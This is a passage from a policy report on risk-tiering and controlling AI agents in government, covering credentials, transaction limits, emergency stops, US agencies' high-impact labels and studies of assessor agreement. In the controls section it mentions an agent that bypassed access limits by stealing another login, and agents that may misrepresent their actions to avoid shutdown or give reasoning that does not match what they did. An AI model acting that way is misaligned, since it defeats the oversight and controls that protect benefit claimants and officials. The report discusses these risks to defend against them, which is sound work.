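**Least privilege** needs little statistical evidence where it makes an action impossible. If the payment system rejects every suspension from the agent's login, the agent cannot use that login to suspend payments. The limit may still have gaps, and IMDA describes how testers looked for them in a property company's agent. Using seven accounts with different access rights, they asked indirect questions about restricted subjects, such as a hotel's revenue, and compared the answers with those given to authorised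 users to detect leaks. A ministry could do the same with caseworkers' accounts. Such a test cannot rule out every gap, and an agent can bypass the limit by stealing another login, as one did in July 2026.

**Short-lived credentials** limit how long stolen access is useful. The six agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, and fresh checks each time an agent uses a sensitive permission. But a faulty or hijacked agent can still do a lot of damage before its credential expires. If it suspended 20 payments a minute, it could stop 300 with a 15-minute credential.

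**Transaction limits** would help in that case. Suppose the payment system accepts no more than 50 suspensions an hour from the agent. If a duty officer took half an hour to stop the faulty agent, the agent could suspend 50 payments instead of 600. The limit works whatever caused the fault, provided the payment system enforces it. It would not prevent ten wrongful suspensions spread over a normal day, because the agent would never reach the limit.

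IMDA's example of a transaction limit comes from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises a maximum total transfer, based on salaries plus a small margin. Special hardware checks each action and blocks any that exceed the agent's authority. The company describes the design but does not report how often the limit has stopped an error.

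**Approval points** can catch those ten daily mistakes. They have the best evidence of the six controls, but the results are not very encouraging. In the experiment described earlier, people approved 40% of an agent's overreaching requests. IMDA suggests also tracking how quickly reviewers respond, because very fast decisions may mean reviewers are tired or trust the agent too much.

**Logs** helped testers in Singapore's sandbox understand why the agent had included irrelevant details. But IMDA warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. The six agencies add that logs can be too long and repetitive to be useful, and that an intruder using a trusted agent's identity can leave records that look legitimate. They recommend preventing agents from writing to the logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

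**An emergency stop** limits the harm after someone notices a problem. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentioned ways to interrupt or halt agents, alongside live monitoring and alerts. For the faulty agent without a transaction limit, cutting the time to stop it from 30 minutes to five would reduce suspensions from 600 to 100. The stop should cut off the agent's access from outside, because the six agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown. The drill should also cover who restores the payments.

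### Events that should reopen a tier

In one of the joint guidance's scenarios, an organisation checks a procurement agent's permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on it, and an attacker later uses its excessive access to change contracts and approve payments. The assessment may have been accurate at the time, but nobody revised it as the agent's role grew.

| Event | Why the old tier may no longer apply | First check for the benefits agent |
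| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version | The same instructions may lead to different actions | Rerun past claims and compare the results |
| New tool | The agent can take new actions or combine old ones in new ways | List what the tool can change |
| New data source | The data may contain errors or planted instructions | Check who can add or alter records |
| New user group | Different people may suffer different harms | Test claims from that group |
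| Incident or near miss | The original estimates may have been too low | Find the cause and everyone affected |
| Wider purpose | Old outputs may now support more serious decisions | Find out who uses the agent's notes |
| Weaker control | The residual risk may have risen | Measure how many errors now get through |

The last event is easy to miss because the agent stays the same. If the ministry cuts its reviewers from seven to four, it should reassess any tier that depended on their approval. IMDA adds declining performance and changes in legal requirements to the reasons for a review.

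The World Economic Forum notes that many agents may share one model, so a new version of that model may reopen several tiers at once. If the central register of agents recorded the model behind each one, staff could quickly find all the assessments to reopen. They would also need suppliers to announce model changes in advance, which the ministry could require in its contracts.

IMDA suggests three levels of review for changes to an agent. Minor changes, such as small improvements to a prompt, get a lighter review. Material changes, such as a new model or more autonomy, may need a full review. Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment.

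It is hard to decide which changes are minor. IMDA itself warns that small modifications can have large effects in complex systems. Adding one sentence to the benefits agent's prompt, "treat a missing reply as a refusal", could stop hundreds of payments. To judge the change by its effect, the ministry could run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 past claims. Staff should compare the results claim by claim, because both versions could suspend 40 claims but affect different people. If more than a few results differ, staff should send the change for full review.

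The Urban Institute, a US research organisation, also links types of change to a review path in its guidance for state and local agencies. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), a living document, is for people who build agents for non-experts, such as a chatbot that helps residents apply for benefits. Cressman accepts that small teams may not meet all the playbook's goals, but says they should record which ones they cannot meet and why, and plan to close the gaps.

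That record would be useful when an agent changes. Suppose the ministry accepted slow log searches while the agent only sent reminder letters. If the ministry later wanted to let the agent propose suspensions, the record would show that staff might need days to find everyone affected by a fault. The ministry could then require faster searches before allowing the change.

### Scheduled reviews or reviews after events?

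A review triggered by an event can start before a change causes much harm. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day, an annual review would come six months later on average, and a quarterly review about six weeks later. An event-triggered review could start the same day, or before the change takes effect if the ministry knows about it in advance.

Event triggers work only if somebody notices and reports the event. A supplier may change a model without telling the ministry, or a service owner may call a major change minor to avoid delay. Some changes are also too gradual to count as events, such as caseworkers reading a little less of each file every month.

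Scheduled reviews can catch these changes, but frequent full reviews take a lot of staff time. Suppose the benefits agent gets 12 updates a year and a full review takes ten staff days. Reviewing every update in full would take 120 staff days. If two updates needed a full review and the other ten needed one day each, the total would be 30. This reduction depends on classifying the updates correctly, so somebody other than the service owner should check a sample of those classed as minor.

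The ministry should use both, as Xavier also proposes. Events would prompt immediate reviews, and a fixed date would limit the gap between reviews, perhaps to three months for an agent involved in suspensions and a year for one that files letters. Approval could expire on that date, so that the agent would lose its permissions if the ministry forgot the review.

The ministry must also decide what the agent may do during a review. The six agencies recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. After a worrying incident, the benefits agent could keep requesting documents but lose its power to suspend payments until the review ended. For a planned model change, the old version could keep running while staff tested the new one, unless the old version had a known fault.

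At each scheduled review, staff should compare the agent's current model, permissions, data sources and users with those in the last approved assessment. Any unexplained difference would be a change that the event triggers missed. If such differences kept appearing, the ministry would need to improve its triggers or review the agent more often.

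## What happened when US agencies classified their own systems?

An organisation that sets its own system's risk tier also decides how much work it must do to comply. US federal agencies do this under OMB's memorandum M-25-21, which lets each agency judge which of its AI uses are high-impact and therefore need testing, monitoring and appeals. Agencies publish their judgements in a yearly inventory, so outsiders can see the labels and how some changed around a compliance deadline.

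### What the 2025 inventory covers

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses, most of which are not agents. *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (Smith, 2026) reports that common uses include summarising documents, finding patterns in data, making predictions and running chatbots. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register that draws on OMB's data file, counts only 1,040 in full use.

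OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) leaves out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most basic and applied research. It also lets an agency report common commercial uses, such as drafting documents or summarising meetings, once for the whole agency, unless a use is high-impact.

Published counts of the participating agencies differ. Government Executive (2026) and Smith give 56, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by Valerie Wirtschafter, gives 41. AI Analytics also found entries from 41 agencies in OMB's data file, which supports the lower figure. The other 15 may have sent OMB something other than individual entries, because even agencies that use no AI must notify OMB.

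US agencies disclosed 69% more AI uses in 2025 than in 2024, partly because reporting improved. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, and the agency told FedScoop that it had started to include research and development (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

### Why the shares differ so much

Agencies marked 445 uses as high-impact, nearly half of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The table uses AI Analytics' counts, and the shares match those in FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*.

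| Agency | High-impact uses | All listed uses | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | 367 | 59% |
| Justice | 114 | 314 | 36% |
| Homeland Security (DHS) | 55 | 238 | 23% |
| Energy | 29 | 340 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 2 | 447 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 1 | 425 | 0.2% |
| **All 41 agencies** | **445** | **3,611** | **12%** |

Some of the gap comes from differences in the agencies' work. NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI stays in research because the safety standards for human spaceflight are strict. That explanation is plausible, and a research tool that nobody relies on for decisions would not meet the definition.

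The nature of the work is a weaker explanation for HHS's low count. VA runs a large hospital system and HHS mostly doesn't, but Brookings counted 89 health and medical uses in HHS's inventory. If only one in ten of those were high-impact, HHS would have about nine from health care alone. It reported two, both still in development, so by its own account it had no high-impact AI in operation.

Four AI uses that HHS had flagged in 2024, under the Biden administration's labels for AI that affects rights or safety, did not have the high-impact label in 2025. One is an agentic system from Palantir that reads notices about children separated from their parents and turns blocks of text into searchable data. HHS wrote that the system only extracts data and that its outputs are not a principal basis for a decision. This may be right if staff also read the notices. If they rely on the extracted data,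 an omission could delay the search for a parent. An outsider could find out which is true by watching how staff work, but HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

Another of the four would give preliminary scores to essays from applicants for health-care scholarships. HHS did not even list it as presumed high-impact, although a low preliminary score could end an application if reviewers focused on the highest-scoring essays.

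Officials also read the definition differently, sometimes within one department. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed the label whenever an output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, also part of DHS, kept the label on such uses while noting that the output was not the sole basis. At the Justice Department, two offices gave opposite labels to what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The offices may use it differently, but their entries don't give enough detail to tell.

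Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision process at all. Officials would probably agree more often on the answer. But that question would also cover a program that translates a payslip for a caseworker, so agencies would spend time testing many minor tools.

Agencies also have an incentive to avoid duties, though its effect on labels is hard to prove because an honest misreading and a convenient one produce the same label. Wirtschafter matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-risk label and 32 lost it. Eight others gained one. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the output was not the principal basis for a decision. An incentive to avoid work could explain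 this pattern, but so could the change in definition, because the 2024 labels covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome.

Officials can also have an incentive to classify systems too high. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Adam Starr, chief information officer at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), complains that agencies too often treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. He argues that an employee who introduces AI risks being accused of misuse, while others benefit. The person who signs the form may therefore prefer a higher label than the office that has to carry out the duties that come with it.

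### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact uses or stop using them. Label changes around that date reveal more than differences between agencies, because the definition stayed the same and the agencies' work probably changed little between January and April. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their inventories.

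| What happened | Agencies |
| --- | --- |
| Reported that they had complied | Labor, NASA, VA |
| Changed uses from high-impact to not high-impact | Environmental Protection Agency (one use), Energy (two) |
| Moved uses back to development or retired them | VA (four), State (one) |
| Published an inventory with no risk category | General Services Administration |
| Listed no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration |
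| Had posted no updated inventory | Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice, DHS |

VA had the most work to do and answered the risk management questions for 90 deployed uses. Labor had one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records. NASA also had only one. NASA said the guardrails were in place, but its inventory showed that monitoring was unfinished and that nobody had completed an independent review. The State Department gave no information about appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

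The Department of Energy's two reclassified uses were Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, and they had been its only deployed high-impact uses. The new label may be correct, since people mostly use such products for office work. But it also meant that the department no longer had to apply the minimum practices to any of its deployed systems. The department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

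Retiring a use can be a good result, because the deadline was meant to stop agencies from running high-impact AI without safeguards. Moving a use "back to development" protects people only if staff stop using it, and the inventory alone cannot show whether they have.

Many of the safeguard answers were missing or incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information, including cases where a safeguard was still "in process". OMB requires these answers only for fully deployed uses, so AI Analytics' figures for all 445 high-impact uses overstate the problem. They show an established appeal process for only 16 uses and no answer for 317.

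DHS posted its update in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compares it with the January version:

- Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards.
- ICE moved a licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to a pilot. It gave no reason and deleted the safeguard answers, which had all been "in-progress".
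- DHS downgraded a visa database and did explain why: officers use it as an advanced search function, and its outputs are not a principal basis for decisions.
- The Transportation Security Administration upgraded a screening tool to high-impact, the only change in that direction.
- ICE retired the "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated from one to five how likely a noncitizen was to disappear while a case was pending.

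Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that when DHS decides a system is less risky, "the file gets thinner". A downgrade should instead come with more explanation than an upgrade, because it removes protections. Readers could find the deletions only by comparing the new inventory with a copy of the old one.

### The hiring memorandum

On 27 August 2026, OPM's director gave agencies a narrower reading of "high-impact" without changing the definition. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, considers four uses of AI to be generally not high-impact:

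- drafting job announcements and related material
- supporting the evaluation of individual applicants, including screening résumés
- checking the file before a final job offer
- analysing completed hiring

The second matters most, because M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact. Kupor argues that if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, the official's own judgement justifies the decision and the AI output is not a principal basis for it. He applies this even to AI that scores and ranks candidates, provided an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers.

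On paper, the conditions require the official to do more than sign. The official has to consider the whole application and be able to reach the same result from the original documents. If officials approve AI outputs without doing this, or record a reason that merely repeats the AI's, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. Kupor also wants agencies to check accuracy by sampling and to document each decision that a use is not high-impact. He presents all this as OPM's view, which OMB's memorandum overrides if the two conflict.

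The exemption is weak because it depends on careful reading, which a busy office is likely to cut first. If an official needs ten minutes to read each job application properly, 1,000 applications take about 167 hours. Reading only the AI's summaries would take a fraction of that time, and agencies are under pressure to hire faster because hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Reading only the summaries would make the use high-impact again. But the agency would already have classified it as not high-impact, so it would not be doing the monitoring that M-25-21 requires for high-impact uses, which could reveal the change.

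Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that the guidance is generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. But he objects that a tool can have a large effect on who gets a job and still not be subject to the safeguards. Kupor also supplies model wording for the written determination, with a blank for the facts of each agency's workflow. An agency that fills in the blank carefully would give a better reason than many in the 2025 inventory, but one that copies the standard phrases would produce a document that looks complete and that nobody could check.

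### What auditors found

VA labels more uses high-impact than any other agency, but it did not give that label to two widely available chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another. Seventy-nine were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. VA had classified Ambient AI Scribe, which also drafts clinical notes, as high-impact and applied safeguards to it.

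VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because chat tools write new text that can end up in a patient's record, rather than finding existing pages. One VA leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". After an earlier warning from the inspectors, a VA official told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians use AI only for support and that staff always make the decisions (*VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says*, 2026).

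The missing label also made it harder to find out whether the tools had caused harm. The inspectors searched a patient safety system that receives about 180,000 reports a year and found no mention of AI. The search could have missed harm involving AI, because the system had no category for AI and VA could not tell which records AI had helped to write. VA has agreed to consider extending the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, with a target date of April 2027.

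At the Department of Agriculture, inspectors picked eight AI uses that looked potentially high-impact from their descriptions and asked for the department's analysis. The department had not performed or documented the required reviews, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026). The inspectors chose the eight deliberately, so the result does not show how common the problem was. They also could not verify that the department's 2024 inventory was complete, because it relied entirely on staff reporting their own systems.

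The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found similar problems at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), GAO reports quality problems in 62 entries in the IRS's inventory of 126 active AI uses. The IRS had left out several tools that help build criminal cases, and had suspended its quality reviews after staff cuts. One entry covered three uses of the same model. The IRS had built the model to choose tax returns for research audits, and two other units now used it to choose audits for suspected noncompliance. GAO wanted separate entries so that the IRS could judge whether each use was high-impact. IRS officials disagreed because all three uses had a similar goal.

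These audits cover only a few agencies, and the others may have done better or worse. The HHS inspector general also announced an *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in July.

### How a tool could catch wrong labels

An oversight tool should require a written reason that someone else can check for every low tier given to a system that affects individual people. M-25-21 requires a written reason for a lower label only when an agency rebuts the presumption, as agencies did for 110 uses in 2025. A reason such as "the output is not a principal basis" only repeats the rule. For the benefits agent, a useful reason would be "a caseworker opens the claim file and the scanning queue before every suspension, and rejected 12% of proposals last quarter".

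Someone outside the service should also check a sample of the low ratings. Suppose a government has 400 uses in its lower tiers and 20 of them belong higher. A random sample of eight would have about a 34% chance of including at least one of the 20, while a sample of 60 would have about a 96% chance. Reviewers could add a few uses that look suspicious, as the Agriculture Department's inspectors did, but should count them separately because they would distort the estimated error rate. They should examine both the form and how staff use the system. At VA, the prompts suggested that staff were using chat tools with clinical notes, which the tools' names didn't indicate.

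The tool should also keep a permanent record of every change of tier. Moving a system back to a pilot, merging two entries or deleting one should count as a change, because each can remove duties just as a lower tier does. An entry for the benefits agent might look like this:

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Change | From the most serious tier to the middle tier, 20 March |
| Reason | The ministry removed the agent's power to suspend payments |
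| Evidence | The payment system rejected 50 test suspensions from the agent's login |
| Proposed by | Head of working-age benefits |
| Checked by | Assessor from outside the benefits division |
| Earlier assessment | Kept in full, including the answers about safeguards |

An upgrade could take effect at once, but a downgrade should take effect only after the outside assessor confirms it, and the old duties should apply until then. If several downgrades arrive in the weeks before a deadline, the assessor should review those first.

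## Do assessors agree on tiers, and do tiers predict harm?

Suppose the head of working-age benefits puts the benefits agent in the middle tier, and the outside assessor puts it in the top one. One of them may have made a mistake, or the tool may be so vague that both answers are reasonable, in which case a third opinion will not help much.

Reliability is the extent to which different assessors, or the same assessor on two occasions, give the same agent the same tier. Predictive validity is the extent to which agents in higher tiers would cause more or worse harm than those in lower tiers if officials treated all agents alike.

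A tool cannot predict harm well unless assessors largely agree on tiers. If the tier depends on who fills in the form, it partly reflects the assessor, and that part cannot predict what the agent will do. If assessors assigned tiers at random, agents in the top and bottom tiers would be equally harmful on average.

Assessors can agree on tiers that don't predict harm. If a ministry set tiers by the first letter of the supplier's name, its assessors would agree on every agent, but the tiers would have nothing to do with harm. A rule that put every agent with a language model in the top tier would be almost as reliable, but it would put the ten-line program that suspends claims after 21 days in a low tier, despite the harm that program can cause.

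### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of agents that two assessors put in the same tier, but it can be very misleading when one tier is rare. Suppose two assessors each sort 100 agents and put six in the top tier, but only one agent is on both lists. They could still agree on as many as 90% of the agents.

| | Second assessor: top tier | Second assessor: lower tier | Total |
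| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First assessor: top tier** | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **First assessor: lower tier** | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| **Total** | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The two assessors agree on 90 of the 100 agents. If each had picked six agents at random, they would still be expected to agree on about 89, because most agents would be on neither list (0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.887).

Cohen's kappa measures how far the assessors did better than chance, as a share of how far they could have done better:

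kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An assessor who put no agents in the top tier would agree with either of these two 94% of the time, but kappa would be 0.

Basic kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. Weighted versions give partial credit when two ratings are close. On a scale with four levels, ratings one level apart earn two-thirds of full credit with linear weights and eight-ninths with quadratic weights. Partial credit is reasonable if the ratings feed into a longer calculation. It is too generous if only the higher level triggers a duty, because the assessors then disagree about whether, for example, the agent needs a caseworker's approval.

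Several studies use Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle more than two assessors and missing ratings. People often treat values below about 0.67 as too low to rely on, but this cut-off is a convention.

### How well do people agree on risk ratings?

The best result comes from *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), in which eight people from universities and industry scored 25 security threats to a protocol that lets AI agents pay for things. All eight scored the same five threats, and each scored ten of the other 20, which gave 120 ratings. They answered 21 specific questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated a severity band from the answers. The calculated band matched a reference band in 111 of the 120 cases, or 92.5%.

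Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, but with only 25 threats the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98. The reference bands also came from a single rater, so the matches show that other people could reproduce that rater's judgement, but not that it was right. The method is encouraging for tiering agents because people who answer narrow questions and leave the arithmetic to a formula can end up in the same band. But Aviv and colleagues told the raters which system design to assume for each threat. An official assessing a real agent has to find out how it is set up, and two officials may find different things.

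Agreement was lower when two assessors had to interpret evidence from real software projects. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), each assessor scored 15 security controls in each of two open-source AI projects, from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest). Their scores were identical in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and within one level of each other in 29. Kappa was 0.41 without weights, 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights, so a vendor could describe the same scores as showing moderate or fairly strong agreement.

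Huang and colleagues think these small differences are unlikely to change their framework's final results much. That may be true of a method that combines many scores, but it would be a less safe assumption where one rating can set the tier, as in the TrustX framework. In seven of the 30 cases, one assessor gave a control the lowest possible score and the other scored it higher. Many disagreements arose where the project's documents described a practice but nothing in the files showed that anyone enforced it. A ministry would face the same problem with a supplier that promises human review in its manual.

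AI judges also seem to agree more when questions are narrow. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) compared three AI judges on 1,200 answers from medical chatbots. Agreement (alpha) was between 0.53 and 0.71 on the severity of problems that can be identified from explicit wording, such as a stated dose. It was 0.31 for overconfident claims, which take clinical judgement to recognise, and 0.48 for overall risk. By analogy, assessors should agree more often on "can the agent suspend a payment without approval?" than on "how severe would a failure be?", though assigning a tier requires answering both.

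Assessors are also inconsistent with their own earlier judgments. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), six clinicians sorted readings from patients at home by urgency, and later graded 20 of the same cases again. On average they repeated their own grade 75.8% of the time, though one did so 55% of the time and another 95%. Two different clinicians gave the same grade 59.7% of the time. Sorting patients is different from sorting agents, but an agency could easily run a similar check by having assessors tier the same agents again a month later. If an assessor doesn't repeat their own tier, there is little point in asking why a colleague chose a different one.

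### High agreement with a low kappa

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) reports a real case that resembles the invented example of the 100 agents. It used 19 fictional patients with rheumatic diseases, each with two treatment plans from AI models and one from a board of specialists. Another AI model rated the risk of all 57 plans twice under the same settings. The two ratings matched for 88% of the plans, but weighted kappa was only 0.16.

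The judge had put 52 of the 57 plans in the top risk category. Two sets of ratings that each put 91% of cases there at random would match at least 83% of the time, so the judge's 88% agreement with itself is only slightly better than chance. When rating whether a plan followed the medical guidelines, the judge matched itself slightly less often, at 84%, but kappa was 0.79 because the answers varied much more.

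Nearly all the cases were serious, so the test barely measured whether the judge can tell serious cases from mild ones. A test of a tiering tool on 50 dangerous agents would have the same flaw. The sample needs enough agents from each tier, and the results should include the full table of which assessor chose which tier, because neither percent agreement nor kappa is enough by itself.

### When experts have different standards

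More training would not remove every disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages on eight factors, including the severity and likelihood of harm. Before rating, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the scales together.

Reliability on the eight factors ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Overall, only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the responses. Raters also disagreed more on serious subjects. On a five-point scale, the average distance from the mean rating was about 0.60 for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts or reinforcing hallucinations, and 0.46 for responses about attention deficit disorder.

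The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a response made the limits of AI clear. One gave 170 responses a 4 out of 5, and another gave 163 of those a 2. Interviews showed that the first was satisfied if the AI did not pose as a therapist and suggested professional help, whereas the second wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to a machine. Both applied their standard consistently, and an average score of 3 would have matched neither psychiatrist's judgment.

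The study had only three raters, and there are more rival schools of thought in psychiatry than there are about what an agent's login can do. But assessors of the benefits agent could easily disagree about reversibility in the same way. One might judge a suspension by how easily a caseworker can lift it, and another by what the claimant could lose in the meantime. Practice sessions alone wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because both readings fit the form. Somebody with authority over the tool has to decide which meaning counts and write it down.

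### Whole agents and the evidence assessors see

The study closest to risk tiering for agents is *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), which rated 30 publicly available agents on a scale from 0 to 7 "stripes". The scale measures how well an agent is engineered, for example whether it can run without limit or take serious actions without approval. More stripes are better, so they are not risk tiers, but the procedure is similar to assigning them. A panel of three AI judges rated 40 features of each agent from its code and documents, and fixed rules turned the ratings into a level.

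| What changed between the two assessments | Agents with the same level | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new panel saw the same files | 27 of 30 | 0.79 |
| A new panel saw different files from the same agent | 11 of 22 | 0.09 |

When the two panels had different files, the levels they assigned agreed no better than chance. Their ratings still agreed well on the features that both had rated (alpha = 0.81). The disagreement over levels came from features that only one panel could rate. A judge who had not seen the code that limits an agent's actions left that item blank, and a blank on a key item could change the level. Comparing only the completed ratings would have missed this source of disagreement.

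In other agreement studies, Aviv and colleagues gave their raters fixed descriptions, and Huang and colleagues used fixed versions of the software. In practice, one ministry may get the supplier's access rules and test logs while another gets only a brochure. A reliability test in which all raters get the same material leaves out this source of disagreement, so it probably makes the tool look more reliable than it is.

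The cut-offs mattered far more than the weights. When Naik and colleagues relaxed the safety requirement by one point, 13 of the 30 levels changed. When they varied the weights and other scoring settings at random 2,000 times, at most one level changed in any trial. Every agent got between 0 and 2 stripes because higher levels require evidence from actual runs, so the reliability of the upper levels is unknown. The judges all came from one family of AI models and may make the same mistakes. Naik and colleagues accept that agreement among these judges cannot replace a comparison with human raters.

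### Do people agree on the EU's categories?

Some direct evidence exists on the EU AI Act, but the only experiment in this report that measured agreement among people used an early draft of the Act. In *Tough Decisions?* (2023), Hanif, Constantino and colleagues had 16 people, seven with legal backgrounds and nine with technical ones, sort eight AI systems into risk tiers. Four systems were obvious cases, such as a spam filter, and four were hard ones, such as a system that detects a lorry driver's fatigue and plays sounds to keep them driving. Each participant sorted half of the systems unaided and the other half with a guide similar to a decision tree. The table shows how well participants agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

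| Cases and participants | Without the guide | With the guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious cases, everyone | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Obvious cases, legal background | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Obvious cases, technical background | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Hard cases, everyone | 0.23 | 0.09 |

On easy cases, the guide raised the share of correct answers among people without legal training from 65.6% to 71.9%. On hard cases, agreement fell almost to chance. With only 16 participants, these differences could be partly luck, and everyone used the guide second, after some practice. But even the best figure in the table is low, and officials mainly need help with the hard cases. Hanif and colleagues suggest that lawyers already shared an intuition about the categories and that the guide made them agree less.

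The final Act has different wording. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built a questionnaire for it and tested it with 78 employees of a large company. Each person classified a system from their own work, so the study could not measure whether two people would agree. Of the 67 who used the finished tool, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. In earlier sessions with observers, several people answered the question on prohibited practices by considering how their system could be misused, although the question was about its intended use. Schnitzer and colleagues knew of no published analysis of how well such classification tools work.

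Two studies compared AI models with reference answers instead. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), a language model and a group of authors and experts agreed on the category for 90% of 138 uses of AI. In all 14 disagreements, the experts found too little information to decide and the model chose low risk. Canada's questionnaire has the same weakness, since not knowing about a risk lowers the score. An AI system in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) did well on prohibited and high-risk systems, scoring 0.87 and 0.85 on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. It struggled to separate limited from minimal risk, which the Act does not define clearly. An official could reasonably use such a model to find systems that deserve a closer look, but its "low risk" answers need more checking, especially when the description has little detail.

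Sorting uses into permitted and prohibited is no easier. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (Poudyal, 2026) applied the written rules of 20 Australian universities to 15 invented cases of students using AI. A second person independently repeated 75 of the 300 classifications, choosing among five categories from "clearly permitted" to "clearly prohibited", including one for cases the rules did not settle. The two coders agreed on 43 of them, with a kappa of 0.395. When the task's instructions explicitly banned AI, however, the classification was the same for all 20 universities. These were rules for students rather than agents, but explicit rules probably help with agents too, so an allow-list that names "suspend one payment after approval" should cause fewer arguments than a rule against "inappropriate" actions.

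### Do higher tiers cause more harm?

None of these studies followed the rated agents to see which later caused harm. Naik and colleagues say they have not yet validated their levels, and propose a study to do so. Huang and colleagues state that their framework does not predict incident rates. Tempest-Walters also leaves the link between scores and outcomes to later research. A top tier may well contain the most dangerous agents, since an agent with power over payments can plausibly do more damage than one without, but no incident records in these studies support that inference.

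A fair test would also have to measure the size of incidents. Most schemes reserve the top tier for agents whose failures would be severe, even if rare. If 100 low-tier agents caused 40 incidents in a year costing £1,000 each, and 100 top-tier agents caused two costing £500,000 each, the top tier would have far fewer incidents but 25 times the loss. Losses are harder to compare than counts because one event can account for most of the total.

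#### Serious incidents are rare

A clean record only limits how high an agent's rate of serious incidents is likely to be. If an agent has a probability *p* of a serious incident each month, the chance of *n* agent-months in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. (One agent running for a year gives 12 agent-months, as do 12 agents running for a month.) That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so after *n* agent-months without a serious incident, officials can be 95% confident that the monthly rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*.

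Showing that the rate is below 2% takes 150 clean agent-months. Showing that it is below 0.5% takes 600, equivalent to 50 agencies each running one similar agent for a year. The ministry's own agent would provide only 12 in its first year. The shortcut is a little rough for so few agent-months, but the exact calculation still allows a monthly risk of up to 22%. A manager who asks for a lower tier because "nothing went wrong last year" therefore has hardly any evidence for it.

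Comparing two tiers takes more data still. Suppose 2% of top-tier agents and 0.5% of lower-tier agents would have a serious incident in a given month. A study should have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, its "power", and only a 5% chance of finding one where none exists. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates and *p̄* is their average, the number of agents needed in each tier is:

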